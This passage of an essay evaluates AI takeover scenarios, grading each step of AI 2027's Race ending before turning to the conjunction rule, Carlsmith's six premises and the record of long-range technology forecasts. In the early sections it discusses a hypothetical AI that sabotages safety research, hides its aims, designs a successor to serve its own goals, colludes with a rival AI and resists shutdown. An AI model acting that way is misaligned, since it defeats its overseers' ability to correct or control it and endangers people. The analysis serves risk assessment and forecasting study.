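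6. A slightly different history: the outcome survives small changes to earlier events. This is Armstrong and colleagues' resiliency check, applied here to a story instead of a trend.
7. Responses: those who stand to lose from a step react as capably as they would in reality. No source states this check in this form. It is a synthesis of Polyscene's interest in replies and the question from the AI Impacts workshop about whether the government wouldn't do something.
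8. Timing: the slowest part of each step fits into the time the author allows. This is also a synthesis, prompted by the sceptics' objection that new technologies usually take much longer to spread than their promoters expect.

### The Race ending, step by step

In the Race ending of *AI 2027*, people keep using an AI they have reason to distrust and eventually lose everything to its successors. The table applies the four checks that suit single steps, assuming at each step that the earlier ones have happened. "Pass" means only that the step is plausible, and "cannot be checked by people" means the answer depends on abilities nobody has observed. Other readers could reasonably disagree with some of the marks.

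| Step | Motives | Capabilities | Responses | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A committee votes to keep using Agent-4 (October 2027) | Pass | Pass | Doubtful | Pass |
| Agent-4 secretly designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own aims (October to November 2027) | Doubtful | Cannot be checked by people | Doubtful | Cannot be checked by people |
| Agent-5 wins officials' trust and gains authority (November 2027 to early 2028) | Pass | Pass | Doubtful | Doubtful |
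| The American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to work together (2028) | Pass | Cannot be checked by people | Doubtful | Cannot be checked by people |
| Robot factories multiply (2028 to 2029) | Pass | Doubtful | Pass | Doubtful |
| A treaty replaces both AIs with a single one (2029) | Pass | Cannot be checked by people | Pass | Doubtful |
| The new AI kills almost everyone (2030) | Doubtful | Cannot be checked by people | Pass | Doubtful |

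The committee's vote is the most plausible part of the scenario because everyone involved is human. China is two months behind, the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and people who fear losing a race often gamble in such conditions. The public response is less convincing. After the leak, Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, but hardly any of this slows the company down once the committee has voted.

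Most of the plot depends on the second step. Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that training has given Agent-4 drives to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. They describe this as one specific hypothesis and say they are very unsure which goals would arise. The motive is doubtful, but researchers can look for similar drives in today's systems. They have no way to check whether Agent-4 would be capable enough. At sixty times human speed, each copy gets about five years of thought in a month, and nobody knows whether that is enough to design a mind that reliably shares Agent-4's aims.

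Agent-5 could win officials' trust with skills that human advisers already have. It is more doubtful that this would happen as quickly as it does in the story, and despite the opposition described there. In late 2026, the story's Defense Department is slow to adopt AI because of its bureaucracy and purchasing rules. Little more than a year later, military leaders are relying on Agent-5, and they soon agree to take people out of some decisions about weapons. An official can start consulting a helpful adviser right away, but armed forces usually take much longer to hand over control of weapons. The Chinese leader also offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and most of the American public wants to negotiate, but the president refuses because America is winning.

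In the scenario, the factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Engineers can at least argue about this step, because they know how factories work. To support this speed, Kokotajlo and colleagues mention that America converted its car factories to make weapons in the Second World War, and that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. The wartime example shows that governments will waive rules and rebuild industries in an emergency. But a car factory does not make its own steel, chips or machine tools, and a robot economy that doubles every year would have to make all of them.

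In the last step, the AI kills people because they are in the way of its expansion. This motive is doubtful, partly because the authors disagreed about it. The AI also scans its victims' brains and stores the copies for study or possible revival. An AI that makes this effort must put some value on people, and it could have left them some land. The victims' failure to resist is plausible only because they have already given up nearly all their power.

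Overall, the plot is well connected. China's earlier theft of an American model keeps the race close, which sways the vote and so allows Agent-4 to design its successor.

The later chapters also contain testable claims. In the story, researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and the copies get better at some safety research, as though the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Real researchers can test whether noise exposes hidden abilities in existing systems.

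Kokotajlo and colleagues openly state one of their most important assumptions, that the AI systems in their story reason in strings of numbers that people cannot read. They expect that people would notice hostile aims much more easily if the systems that automate AI research still reasoned in mostly honest English, and they say their story would then be considerably more optimistic. A less obvious assumption is that hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 all keep the same secret. Human conspiracies of that size nearly always leak, but copies of a single mind might behave quite differently.

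The Race ending fails the check for a slightly different history, as its authors know. If two of the ten committee members had voted differently, the story would have continued with the Slowdown ending. The later version by AI Futures Project, which has two close rivals, is a good use of the check, but it also makes another important change, so readers cannot tell how much difference the rivals made.

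### Whether a plausible story can be wrong

A critic may object that judging scenarios by plausibility lets authors take credit for foresight when events resemble their story, and say it was only one possibility when they don't. Even Shell's famous success is open to this objection, because a team that has one story with an oil crisis and one without will almost certainly have a story that roughly matches what happens.

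The planners reply that their scenarios aren't predictions. *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, by Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues, advises organisations to get better at coping with uncertainty instead of trying to predict the future. A fire drill can be worthwhile even if the building never burns down, but it fails if people find a locked exit and leave it locked. In *AI 2027*, the company has put the AI model Agent-4 in charge of its computer security by the time researchers suspect it of sabotage. A real company can ask who would be able to shut down a model in that position, and the answer is useful however unlikely the story is.

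A judgement of plausibility can also be wrong. Calling a story plausible means claiming that every step is possible, so a single impossible step refutes the claim. If researchers proved that no AI could pass its aims on to a successor, the Race ending would stop being plausible. People can also wrongly rule out something that then happens, as Polyscene did with the European factories.

This is a good defence of scenarios that people use for cheap preparations, but expensive preparations are harder to justify without at least a rough probability. Suppose a manufacturer could spend $2 million a year on spare parts that would save it $50 million if a canal closed. The parts are worth buying if the chance of a closure is above 4% a year. The managers need to know whether it is, even if they don't need an exact figure, and they can't learn that from a plausible story about a closed canal.

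Planners can therefore use both plausibility and probability, with stories to find the dangers and rough numbers to decide how much to spend on them. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, likewise argue that the field should try richer combinations of the two instead of choosing between them, though they call their findings tentative. A plausible story of AI takeover is reason enough for a company to rehearse shutting down its own model. A government considering whether to halt AI development for years would also want to know whether the danger is closer to one in ten or one in ten thousand.

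## What added detail does to a scenario's probability and to readers' belief

A story of AI takeover becomes easier to believe as its author adds names, motives and dates, but each addition gives it another way to be wrong. Anyone who needs even a rough probability, such as a government weighing an expensive precaution, has to correct for the persuasive effect of detail. They can also correct too much, multiplying together the probabilities of so many details that their estimate of a real danger falls almost to zero.

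### The conjunction rule

The governor in the election story can win after a recount or without one, but not both. If A is the governor's victory and B is the recount, then

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

No probability is below zero, so P(A and B) cannot be larger than P(A). This proves the conjunction rule. The two probabilities are equal only if the governor has no chance of winning without a recount. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, point out that the rule holds whether or not the two events are related, and whatever probabilities a person starts with.

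To find the probability of a longer story, we multiply the chances of its steps, each given the earlier ones, as we did for the eight details of the governor's election. If a takeover story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An eleventh step with an 80% chance would lower that to below 9%. But adding a detail that is certain to follow from the others leaves the probability unchanged, so a story's length is a poor guide to how likely it is.

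### Several routes to one ending

An ending can be much more probable than any one story that leads to it. Suppose five ten-step stories like this one all end in an AI takeover, and whether one comes true doesn't affect the chances of the others. Each has about an 89% chance of failing, so the chance that all five fail is 0.893⁵, or 57%, and the chance that at least one comes true is 43%. If the stories exclude one another, because only one AI can be the first to take over, their chances add up to 54%.

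Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point when they say that many routes lead to the ending of the Sable story. But five routes that one author imagines for one technology are unlikely to be independent, since they might all require, for example, that training gives an AI aims nobody intended. The table shows how much such a shared condition matters if each route keeps its overall chance of 10.7% and the routes are independent once the condition holds.

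| Chance of the shared condition | Chance of each route if it holds | Overall chance of at least one route |
|---|---|---|
| No shared condition | 10.7% | 43% |
| 50% | 21% | 35% |
| 20% | 54% | 20% |
| 10.7% | 100% | 10.7% |

If every route to an outcome depends on the same condition, the outcome can't be more likely than that condition. If the condition has a 20% chance and five routes already bring the total close to 20%, a hundred more would add almost nothing.

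### Steps that share a cause

Shared causes usually have the opposite effect on the steps of a single story. Suppose a reader thinks AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard to automate. Each of ten steps has a 95% chance if it is easy and a 65% chance if it is hard. Each step then has an 80% chance overall, so a reader who again multiplied as if the steps were independent would get 11%. But the chance that all ten steps succeed is about 60% if automation is easy and about 1% if it is hard, which averages to 31%.

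The careless reader used each step's probability as it looks today, but the correct calculation uses its probability given that the earlier steps have happened. After nine successes, automation is almost certainly easy, so the tenth step has a 94% chance of succeeding.

Earlier steps can also make later ones less likely. If researchers caught an AI sabotaging their work, a frightened government might shut the project down. A reader has to decide which effect is stronger at each point in the story, and there is no general formula for that.

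### Experiments on detail and belief

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The forecasters rated the more detailed event more than three times as likely, although it cannot happen unless the simpler one does.

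Canadian students did much the same. They estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood.

Added detail seems to be much more convincing when it supplies a believable cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey, was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second cannot be more likely, but 58% chose it. The share fell to 29% when the person over 55 was instead an unrelated Mr G., whose age did not help to explain Mr F.'s heart attack.

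Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by probability. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more probable than his being a drug addict. That share rose to 50% when the finding also said he had done it to stop the employee talking to the police.

Motives and causal connections make a story plausible by the planners' standards, but a writer who adds them may also lead readers to overrate the story's probability.

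However, the Istanbul result does not show which group was wrong. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody gave two contradictory answers. The group that read about Poland may have estimated too high, or the other group may have estimated too low because it could not think of a reason for the superpowers to break off relations. In that second case, the extra detail helped. A takeover scenario could similarly correct readers who had dismissed its ending only because they had never imagined how it could come about.

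Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they think using scenarios as the main tool for estimating probabilities can be "highly misleading". One reason is that people tend to overrate a plan's chance of success relative to its chance of failure when success requires a series of likely steps and failure could happen in many ways that each seem unlikely. Readers are prone to this mistake with stories in which an AI carries out a long plan.

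Just imagining an event can also change how likely it seems. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the victory it had imagined as more likely than the other group did. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues ran an experiment about an illness that was supposedly spreading on a university campus. Students who imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who only read about it. But when the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, imagining the illness made it seem less likely. If the same applies to AI, readers will overrate the chance of a takeover by robots and viruses and underrate the chance of one by methods that nobody can picture.

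The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, found that working through detailed scenarios made experts' probabilities inconsistent. He was testing whether scenarios improve judgement, as scenario consultants claim they do by getting clients to imagine a wider range of futures and so reducing overconfidence. After working through scenarios for countries such as Canada, the experts were more willing to believe in unfamiliar futures but did not lower the probabilities of the others enough to compensate. As a result, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 1 (Econlib 2006, a post about Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*).

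If exactly one of three outcomes must happen, giving them probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30% is a mistake, because the total is 120%. Someone who believed those numbers should be willing to pay $1.20 for three tickets that together are certain to pay out $1. The open-minded experts whom Tetlock called foxes usually forecast better than those committed to one big theory, but they made this mistake more severely in the scenario exercises, where they could find something believable in almost every scenario.

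Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found a similar effect among experts, who judged a violent outcome to the Cuban missile crisis more likely after breaking down the ways it could have turned violent. People who read many AI scenarios face the same risk. Reading more scenarios should teach them about the possibilities, but the probabilities still have to add up to 1.

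### A different explanation of the conjunction effect

Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, doubt that people in these experiments are reasoning badly. They studied Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example, which describes Linda, a woman who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. In the original study, 85% of people thought Linda was more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller.

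Maguire and colleagues split 191 computer science students at Maynooth University in Ireland into two groups. One group read a short description of Linda and chose whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller, and 64% chose the feminist bank teller. The other group read that programmers had searched a large social media database for people with Linda's characteristics and that the search had, by chance, returned a single record. Only 39% of this group thought the record was more likely to list both her job and her feminism than her job alone.

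The researchers think that people who read about Linda assume she is a real person they could learn more about, and judge each statement by how much it would surprise them. Hearing that Linda is a bank teller suggests that she has changed since her student days, but hearing that she is also a feminist suggests that she is still much the same. The longer statement is therefore less surprising, although it is also less probable. The database version involves only a random draw, with no person to learn about. In a second experiment, the effect also shrank when participants could learn how the outcomes came about.

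Maguire and colleagues go too far when they argue that the conjunction rule does not apply to most everyday situations. Their proof is about a measure of surprise that they use in place of probability, and they admit that a bet on two things together can never pay out as often as a bet on one of them. Their explanation also does not fit all of the earlier evidence. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to bet on sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, where there was no hidden personality to learn about. About two-thirds preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without its first green, although the shorter one appears whenever the longer one does.

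Even so, people reading a scenario may judge how surprising it is instead of how probable it is. Someone who finishes *AI 2027* and thinks "yes, that is how it would go" has found the story plausible because nothing in it surprised them, without judging its probability.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Readers who know about the conjunction rule can make the opposite mistake and judge a detailed scenario too improbable. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass, from the early free-for-all to the final contest at the party convention, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six halves gives 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. With 50% for each of the two remaining stages, his chance would have been 25%, but prediction markets,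 where people bet on the result, put it at 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses this case to illustrate how people can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into stages. He identifies three errors:

1. People estimate each stage as it looks today, without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Even those who try to assume it rarely change their minds as much as they would if they saw it happen.
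2. They treat a stage as necessary when there are ways around it.
3. They avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so every extra stage pushes the answer down.

Marcus's calculation for *AI 2027* is an example of the first error.

The third error can make the final probability far too low even when the estimate for each stage looks reasonable. Suppose a letter has to pass through ten stages to reach its recipient, and each goes right 99% of the time. The letter will arrive about 90% of the time. Someone who thinks it overconfident to put any stage above 90% will calculate only a 35% chance that it arrives. Yudkowsky observes that people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially likely to do this.

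Events forecast at 2% should happen one time in fifty, so one surprising result does not prove that such a forecast was foolish. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an Alignment Forum article, Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance. His more likely mistake was assuming that a candidate who had already survived four stages would still have only a 50% chance at each of the fifth and sixth.

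Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use this style of reasoning, which seems too strong. Multiplying conditional probabilities is a correct way to find the probability that a series of events will all happen, and some outcomes do require many events. In a comment quoted under Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Other commenters objected that calling it a fallacy lets people dismiss a calculation without showing what is wrong with it. A critic should have to say which of the three errors a forecaster has made.

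### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, knew about these problems when he applied the method to AI catastrophe in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the danger into six premises about the world by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. In 2023, a group of superforecasters estimated the same probabilities, and Carlsmith published their medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table gives both sets of estimates, with the product of the probabilities up to each row.

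| Premise | Carlsmith | Multiplied so far | Superforecasters | Multiplied so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
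| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith arrived at about 5% this way. His premises don't specify a company, country or weapon, so the figure covers a vast number of stories. By the conjunction rule, anyone who accepts it must give each of those stories a probability below 5%.

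He called his numbers unstable. The result ranged from about 1% with low estimates for all six premises to about 40% with high ones. To check whether the number of premises was lowering the answer, he rewrote the argument with only three and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also warned that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to go a certain way for its conclusion to hold.

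Carlsmith regarded 5% as a lower bound, even for catastrophes of this kind, because AI could seize power without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive to do so. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

The superforecasters thought dangerous AI was more likely than Carlsmith did, but were much more confident that people would contain it. When they directly estimated the chance that all six premises were true, their median was 1%, five times the figure produced by multiplying their median answers to the separate questions. We would expect this gap if splitting up the question lowered their estimates, but some of it may come from how Good Judgment, the company that ran the survey, combined the answers. The median answers to different questions usually come from different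 people, so their product may not match anyone's opinion.

Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10% in May 2022. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future. This claim is broader, since it has no 2070 deadline and does not require the six premises. The original 5% is now mainly useful as an example of the method.

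Lifland raised a deeper objection to the method in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith's premises describe what has to happen for a catastrophe, which encourages readers to look for a point where someone prevents it. Lifland thought it might be better to ask what has to happen for people to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, people reach safety only 33% of the time. Reluctance to give any step a probability near 100% makes whichever outcome is split into steps look unlikely. Readers can do the calculation both ways and investigate any large disagreement between the answers.

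How a forecaster combines estimates can matter more than new evidence. In the 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a writer explains how their estimate of the risk from AI rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year. The writer had assigned probabilities to eleven claims, such as that AGI is not coming soon or that AI will not be a physical threat, any one of which would be a reason to expect no catastrophe. The risk calculated from these claims rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%. Most of the increase in the final estimate came from dropping several large downward adjustments and giving superforecasters a weight of 60% instead of 80%. With the old weight, the new estimate would have been about 9%. Since this one debatable choice can roughly halve the estimate, reporting it to two decimal places overstates its accuracy.

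### Which details carry the claim

Yudkowsky discusses the Istanbul experiment in an older essay, *Burdensome Details*. The forecasters could not compare the two versions, so they could have avoided the error only by being wary of every "and". He recommends taking a story apart and asking of each piece, "How do we know this detail?" If a futurist predicts that China will break an arms control agreement and start a war with tiny machines, we should ask how the futurist knows it will be China. Evidence that somebody might break such an agreement is not evidence for the rest of the story.

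To apply this to an AI scenario, a reader first decides which claim to judge, then imagines that one detail is false and something else ordinary happened instead. If the claim could easily still be true, the detail only illustrates it, so the reader should not multiply the claim's probability by the detail's, or become more confident because the detail is vivid. If the claim would fail, it depends on the detail, and the detail needs its own evidence. The reader should then state the detail as broadly as the claim allows and estimate its probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

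For example, suppose the claim is that people will lose control of AI because they keep relying on systems they have reason to distrust. In the Race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee's six-to-four vote only illustrates this claim, since a president or chief executive could make the same decision alone. China's theft of an American model is also an illustration, because a rival company or impatient investors could put the people in charge under enough pressure to accept the risk. The claim doesn't need the biological weapons either, since people have already lost control by the time the AI uses them. It does depend on that pressure, on the AI's unintended aims, and on its ability to keep people from correcting those aims.

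Which details matter depends on the claim being judged. Someone judging whether superhuman AI will arrive by 2028 can ignore Agent-4's aims, but has to ask whether the length of the tasks AI can complete will keep doubling as fast as the story requires.

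## How well people have foreseen distant eras

Defenders of strange AI scenarios often say that describing a world run by superhuman AI is like someone in 1700 or 1900 describing today's world. Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out that an accurate account of the present would have sounded absurd in 1925, so nobody should reject a story just because it sounds strange.

But the comparison gives little reason to believe any particular strange story. Suppose someone in 1900 collects 1,000 stories about life today, of which 900 are strange, 100 are familiar, and exactly one is true. Even if there is a 95% chance that the true story is strange, each strange story has on average only about a 1 in 950 chance of being true, compared with 1 in 2,000 for each familiar story. A strange story is then about twice as likely to be true as a familiar one, but still very unlikely.

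People ran the world in 1700 and 1900, and they still do. A writer in 1900 could safely assume that people today would fall in love, quarrel over money and grow old, but nobody can assume anything so definite about superhuman AI. The record of past forecasts is therefore a better guide to the chapters of an AI scenario in which people still make the decisions than to the rest. However, most AI scenarios look only five or fifteen years ahead, a much shorter span than that from 1900 to today.

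In 1901, H. G. Wells tried to describe the coming century in *Anticipations*, which contains dozens of predictions. Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, graded them and found about 80% at least partly right and 60% "extremely accurate", according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*. Wells expected most people to travel in their own road vehicles, and English, or perhaps French, to become the world's main language. He mentioned aeroplanes only in a footnote. He apparently never considered that women might go out to work in nearly the same numbers as men, and he expected a version of Unitarian Protestantism to become the dominant faith.

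This score is impressive, but it comes from a single grader, and Wells's forecasts are famous partly because so many came true. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked how well past thinkers predicted the future if we don't select the ones who became famous for being right, and several researchers have tried to find out.

### One hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a strategist who had written stories about nuclear war at RAND, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. It lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each forecast from 1, for a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that left them wondering what Kahn and Wiener were thinking. About 45% of the forecasts passed, meaning their average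 score was 2 or lower.

The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business, and satellite broadcasts straight to people's homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright sorted the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. The economist John Kay had noticed a similar pattern a few years earlier. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), he explains that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected far more change than happened in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life, but too little in electronics.

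A score of 45% is hard to judge by itself, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same innovations were. It looks much worse compared with Kahn and Wiener's own confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims that these innovations would arrive by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers whether they meant something weaker, but points to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they offered odds equivalent to probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they thought everything on the first list was more likely than anything on the second, they must have given each innovation on the first a chance above 83%, so they should have expected at least 83 of the 100 to arrive.

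### Kurzweil and three novelists

The inventor Ray Kurzweil described life in 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the 2009 material into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers who answered Armstrong directly gave "true" or "weakly true" in 42% of their grades and "false" or "weakly false" in 46%. For a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%. By one count, Kurzweil had given himself a score of 127 out of 147, or 86%.

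Even counting the predictions is difficult. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, giving a score of one out of two to a forecast that was basically wrong.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse when volunteers graded them the same way. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports that 52% were graded false, and that those graded false or weakly false outnumbered those graded true or weakly true by almost three to one.

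Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to grade the predictions of people who had thought about future technology but were famous for something else. He chose three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and commissioned Arb Research, a small research firm, to score their predictions. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction, excluded their fiction, and scored every prediction it found. The table covers the predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. The last two columns show how the treatment of unclear cases and near misses affects the scores.

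| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving those out | Share right, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov made some strikingly accurate predictions in 1964. He wrote that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a manned expedition in preparation. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1949 that there would be robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein's correct predictions were mostly easy ones, such as that there would be no time travel. Arb could settle 17 of his difficult predictions, and one was right.

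### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Karnofsky thinks these results look fine. Asimov and Clarke were right nearly half the time about fairly specific events decades away, and they seem to have put little effort into their predictions, giving no probabilities and hardly any reasons. People who forecast AI today collect evidence, survey researchers and practise putting numbers on their uncertainty, so Karnofsky expects them to do better. Even if they do no better than Asimov, he thinks an even chance of being right about something so important is enough to take it seriously. He accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but thinks overconfident forecasters can still say something useful.

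The programmer Dan Luu (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion after grading the predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others' predictions were too vague or too distant to score.

The choice of forecasters explains part of the disagreement. Luu's futurists mostly made their living from bold visions of the future, while Karnofsky's three were novelists who also made predictions. But Kurzweil appears in both analyses, and his score ranges from 3% to 42% depending on who grades which predictions, so the grading rules must also matter a great deal.

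Luu reads predictions as written. If Kurzweil said that something would be routine by 2010 and only a prototype existed, Luu counts the prediction as wrong and considers "weakly true" a euphemism. Luu also objects to how Karnofsky used the grades for 2019. Those grades came from adding up all the votes, but some volunteers skipped predictions, so the share of votes for a grade can differ from the share of predictions that earned it. When Luu averaged the votes on each prediction instead, only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true".

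Luu is right about the votes, but averaging has its own bias. A prediction averages out as "true" or "false" only if nearly every volunteer agrees. By Luu's method, only 32 predictions (30%) were false and most fell somewhere in between, although about half of all votes were "false". Kurzweil still did badly, but the 3% figure makes him look worse than the volunteers thought he was.

Counting every near miss as an error lowers the novelists' scores by at most nine percentage points, as the table shows, which still leaves them far above Luu's futurists. Vague claims probably affect the scores more. Arb marked Asimov correct for writing that people "may well" use the computer's ability to foster creativity to its fullest. Luu would not count this as a prediction, because it would be true whatever happened. Luu would also exclude claims that an existing trend would become slightly more important.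 Removing such easy successes would lower the scores, though nobody has worked out by how much.

*Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (Spicer, 2025) provides a little independent evidence about Arb's grading. Spicer had a language model extract and grade Asimov's predictions in a single newspaper article. The model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both had found, and tended to be harsher overall. This suggests that Arb was only somewhat lenient.

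Luu also argues that putting a probability on a guess doesn't improve it, an objection to present-day forecasts that would stand even if the novelists had done well. One model that Karnofsky relied on to forecast transformative AI by 2100 gave probabilities from 34% to 88%, depending on how much cheaper computing became after 2025, and Luu found no good basis for the price decline it used. Luu thinks the people who did predict well, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their subject in depth and examined their own mistakes. Luu admits picking these better forecasters from memory, which could easily favour people who were lucky.

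Neither reading gives us a reliable success rate to apply to AI scenarios. Luke Muehlhauser looked for one and reports in *How feasible is long range forecasting* (2019) that old forecasts are often too imprecise to judge, that the facts needed to check them may be hard to find, and that forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Still, thoughtful people sometimes get specific things right decades ahead, so dismissing every long-range scenario is a mistake. But no group in these studies that made bold, specific predictions did well enough to justify near-certainty about any particular scenario.

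### Does expertise help?

People who can't check a forecast tend to judge it by who made it. Armstrong and colleagues examined how reliable this is in two famous episodes from early AI research. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two other leading researchers proposed that ten people spend the following summer at Dartmouth College working on how machines could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. They knew more about computers than almost anyone, had divided the work into sensible parts, and were looking only a year ahead. An observer had excellent reasons to believe them, but most of the problems took many decades to solve.

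Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, wrote a paper for RAND comparing AI research to alchemy. He argued that its early successes would not carry over to harder problems, because programs could not cope with ambiguity or pick out what mattered in a situation as people do. Many AI researchers dismissed him, but he foresaw the difficulties of the next few decades much better than they did. His criticism was right about the methods of the 1960s, but he was wrong to extend it to digital computers in general, since current language models handle ambiguous sentences well.

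Two episodes that are famous because the experts were wrong can't show how often experts are wrong. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examined predictions Americans made about technology in those fifty years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. People who predicted that things would stay the same did no better than people who predicted change.

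Expertise helped with at least one question in world politics. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analyzes forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Specialists and generalists had estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists did better on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where specialists had no advantage.

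In his earlier book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. The newer result is a narrow exception. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance, whereas the arrival of superhuman AI would be fast and unfamiliar. They also list serious weaknesses in their data, including small samples, a crude measure of expertise and forecasters who had to hurry.

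They also recalculated the scores as though Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and the specialists' advantage grew. When they assumed instead that there had been a nuclear war, the advantage disappeared. We see only one course of history, so any forecaster's score depends partly on how several close calls turned out.

People also misjudge long periods because they underestimate how quickly small risks add up, as in Lifland's example of rare monthly events. Tetlock and colleagues point out that a 1% chance of nuclear war each year comes to about 63% over a century if the years are independent, but someone who applies the yearly figure to the whole century will say 1%.

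### What people foresee and what they miss

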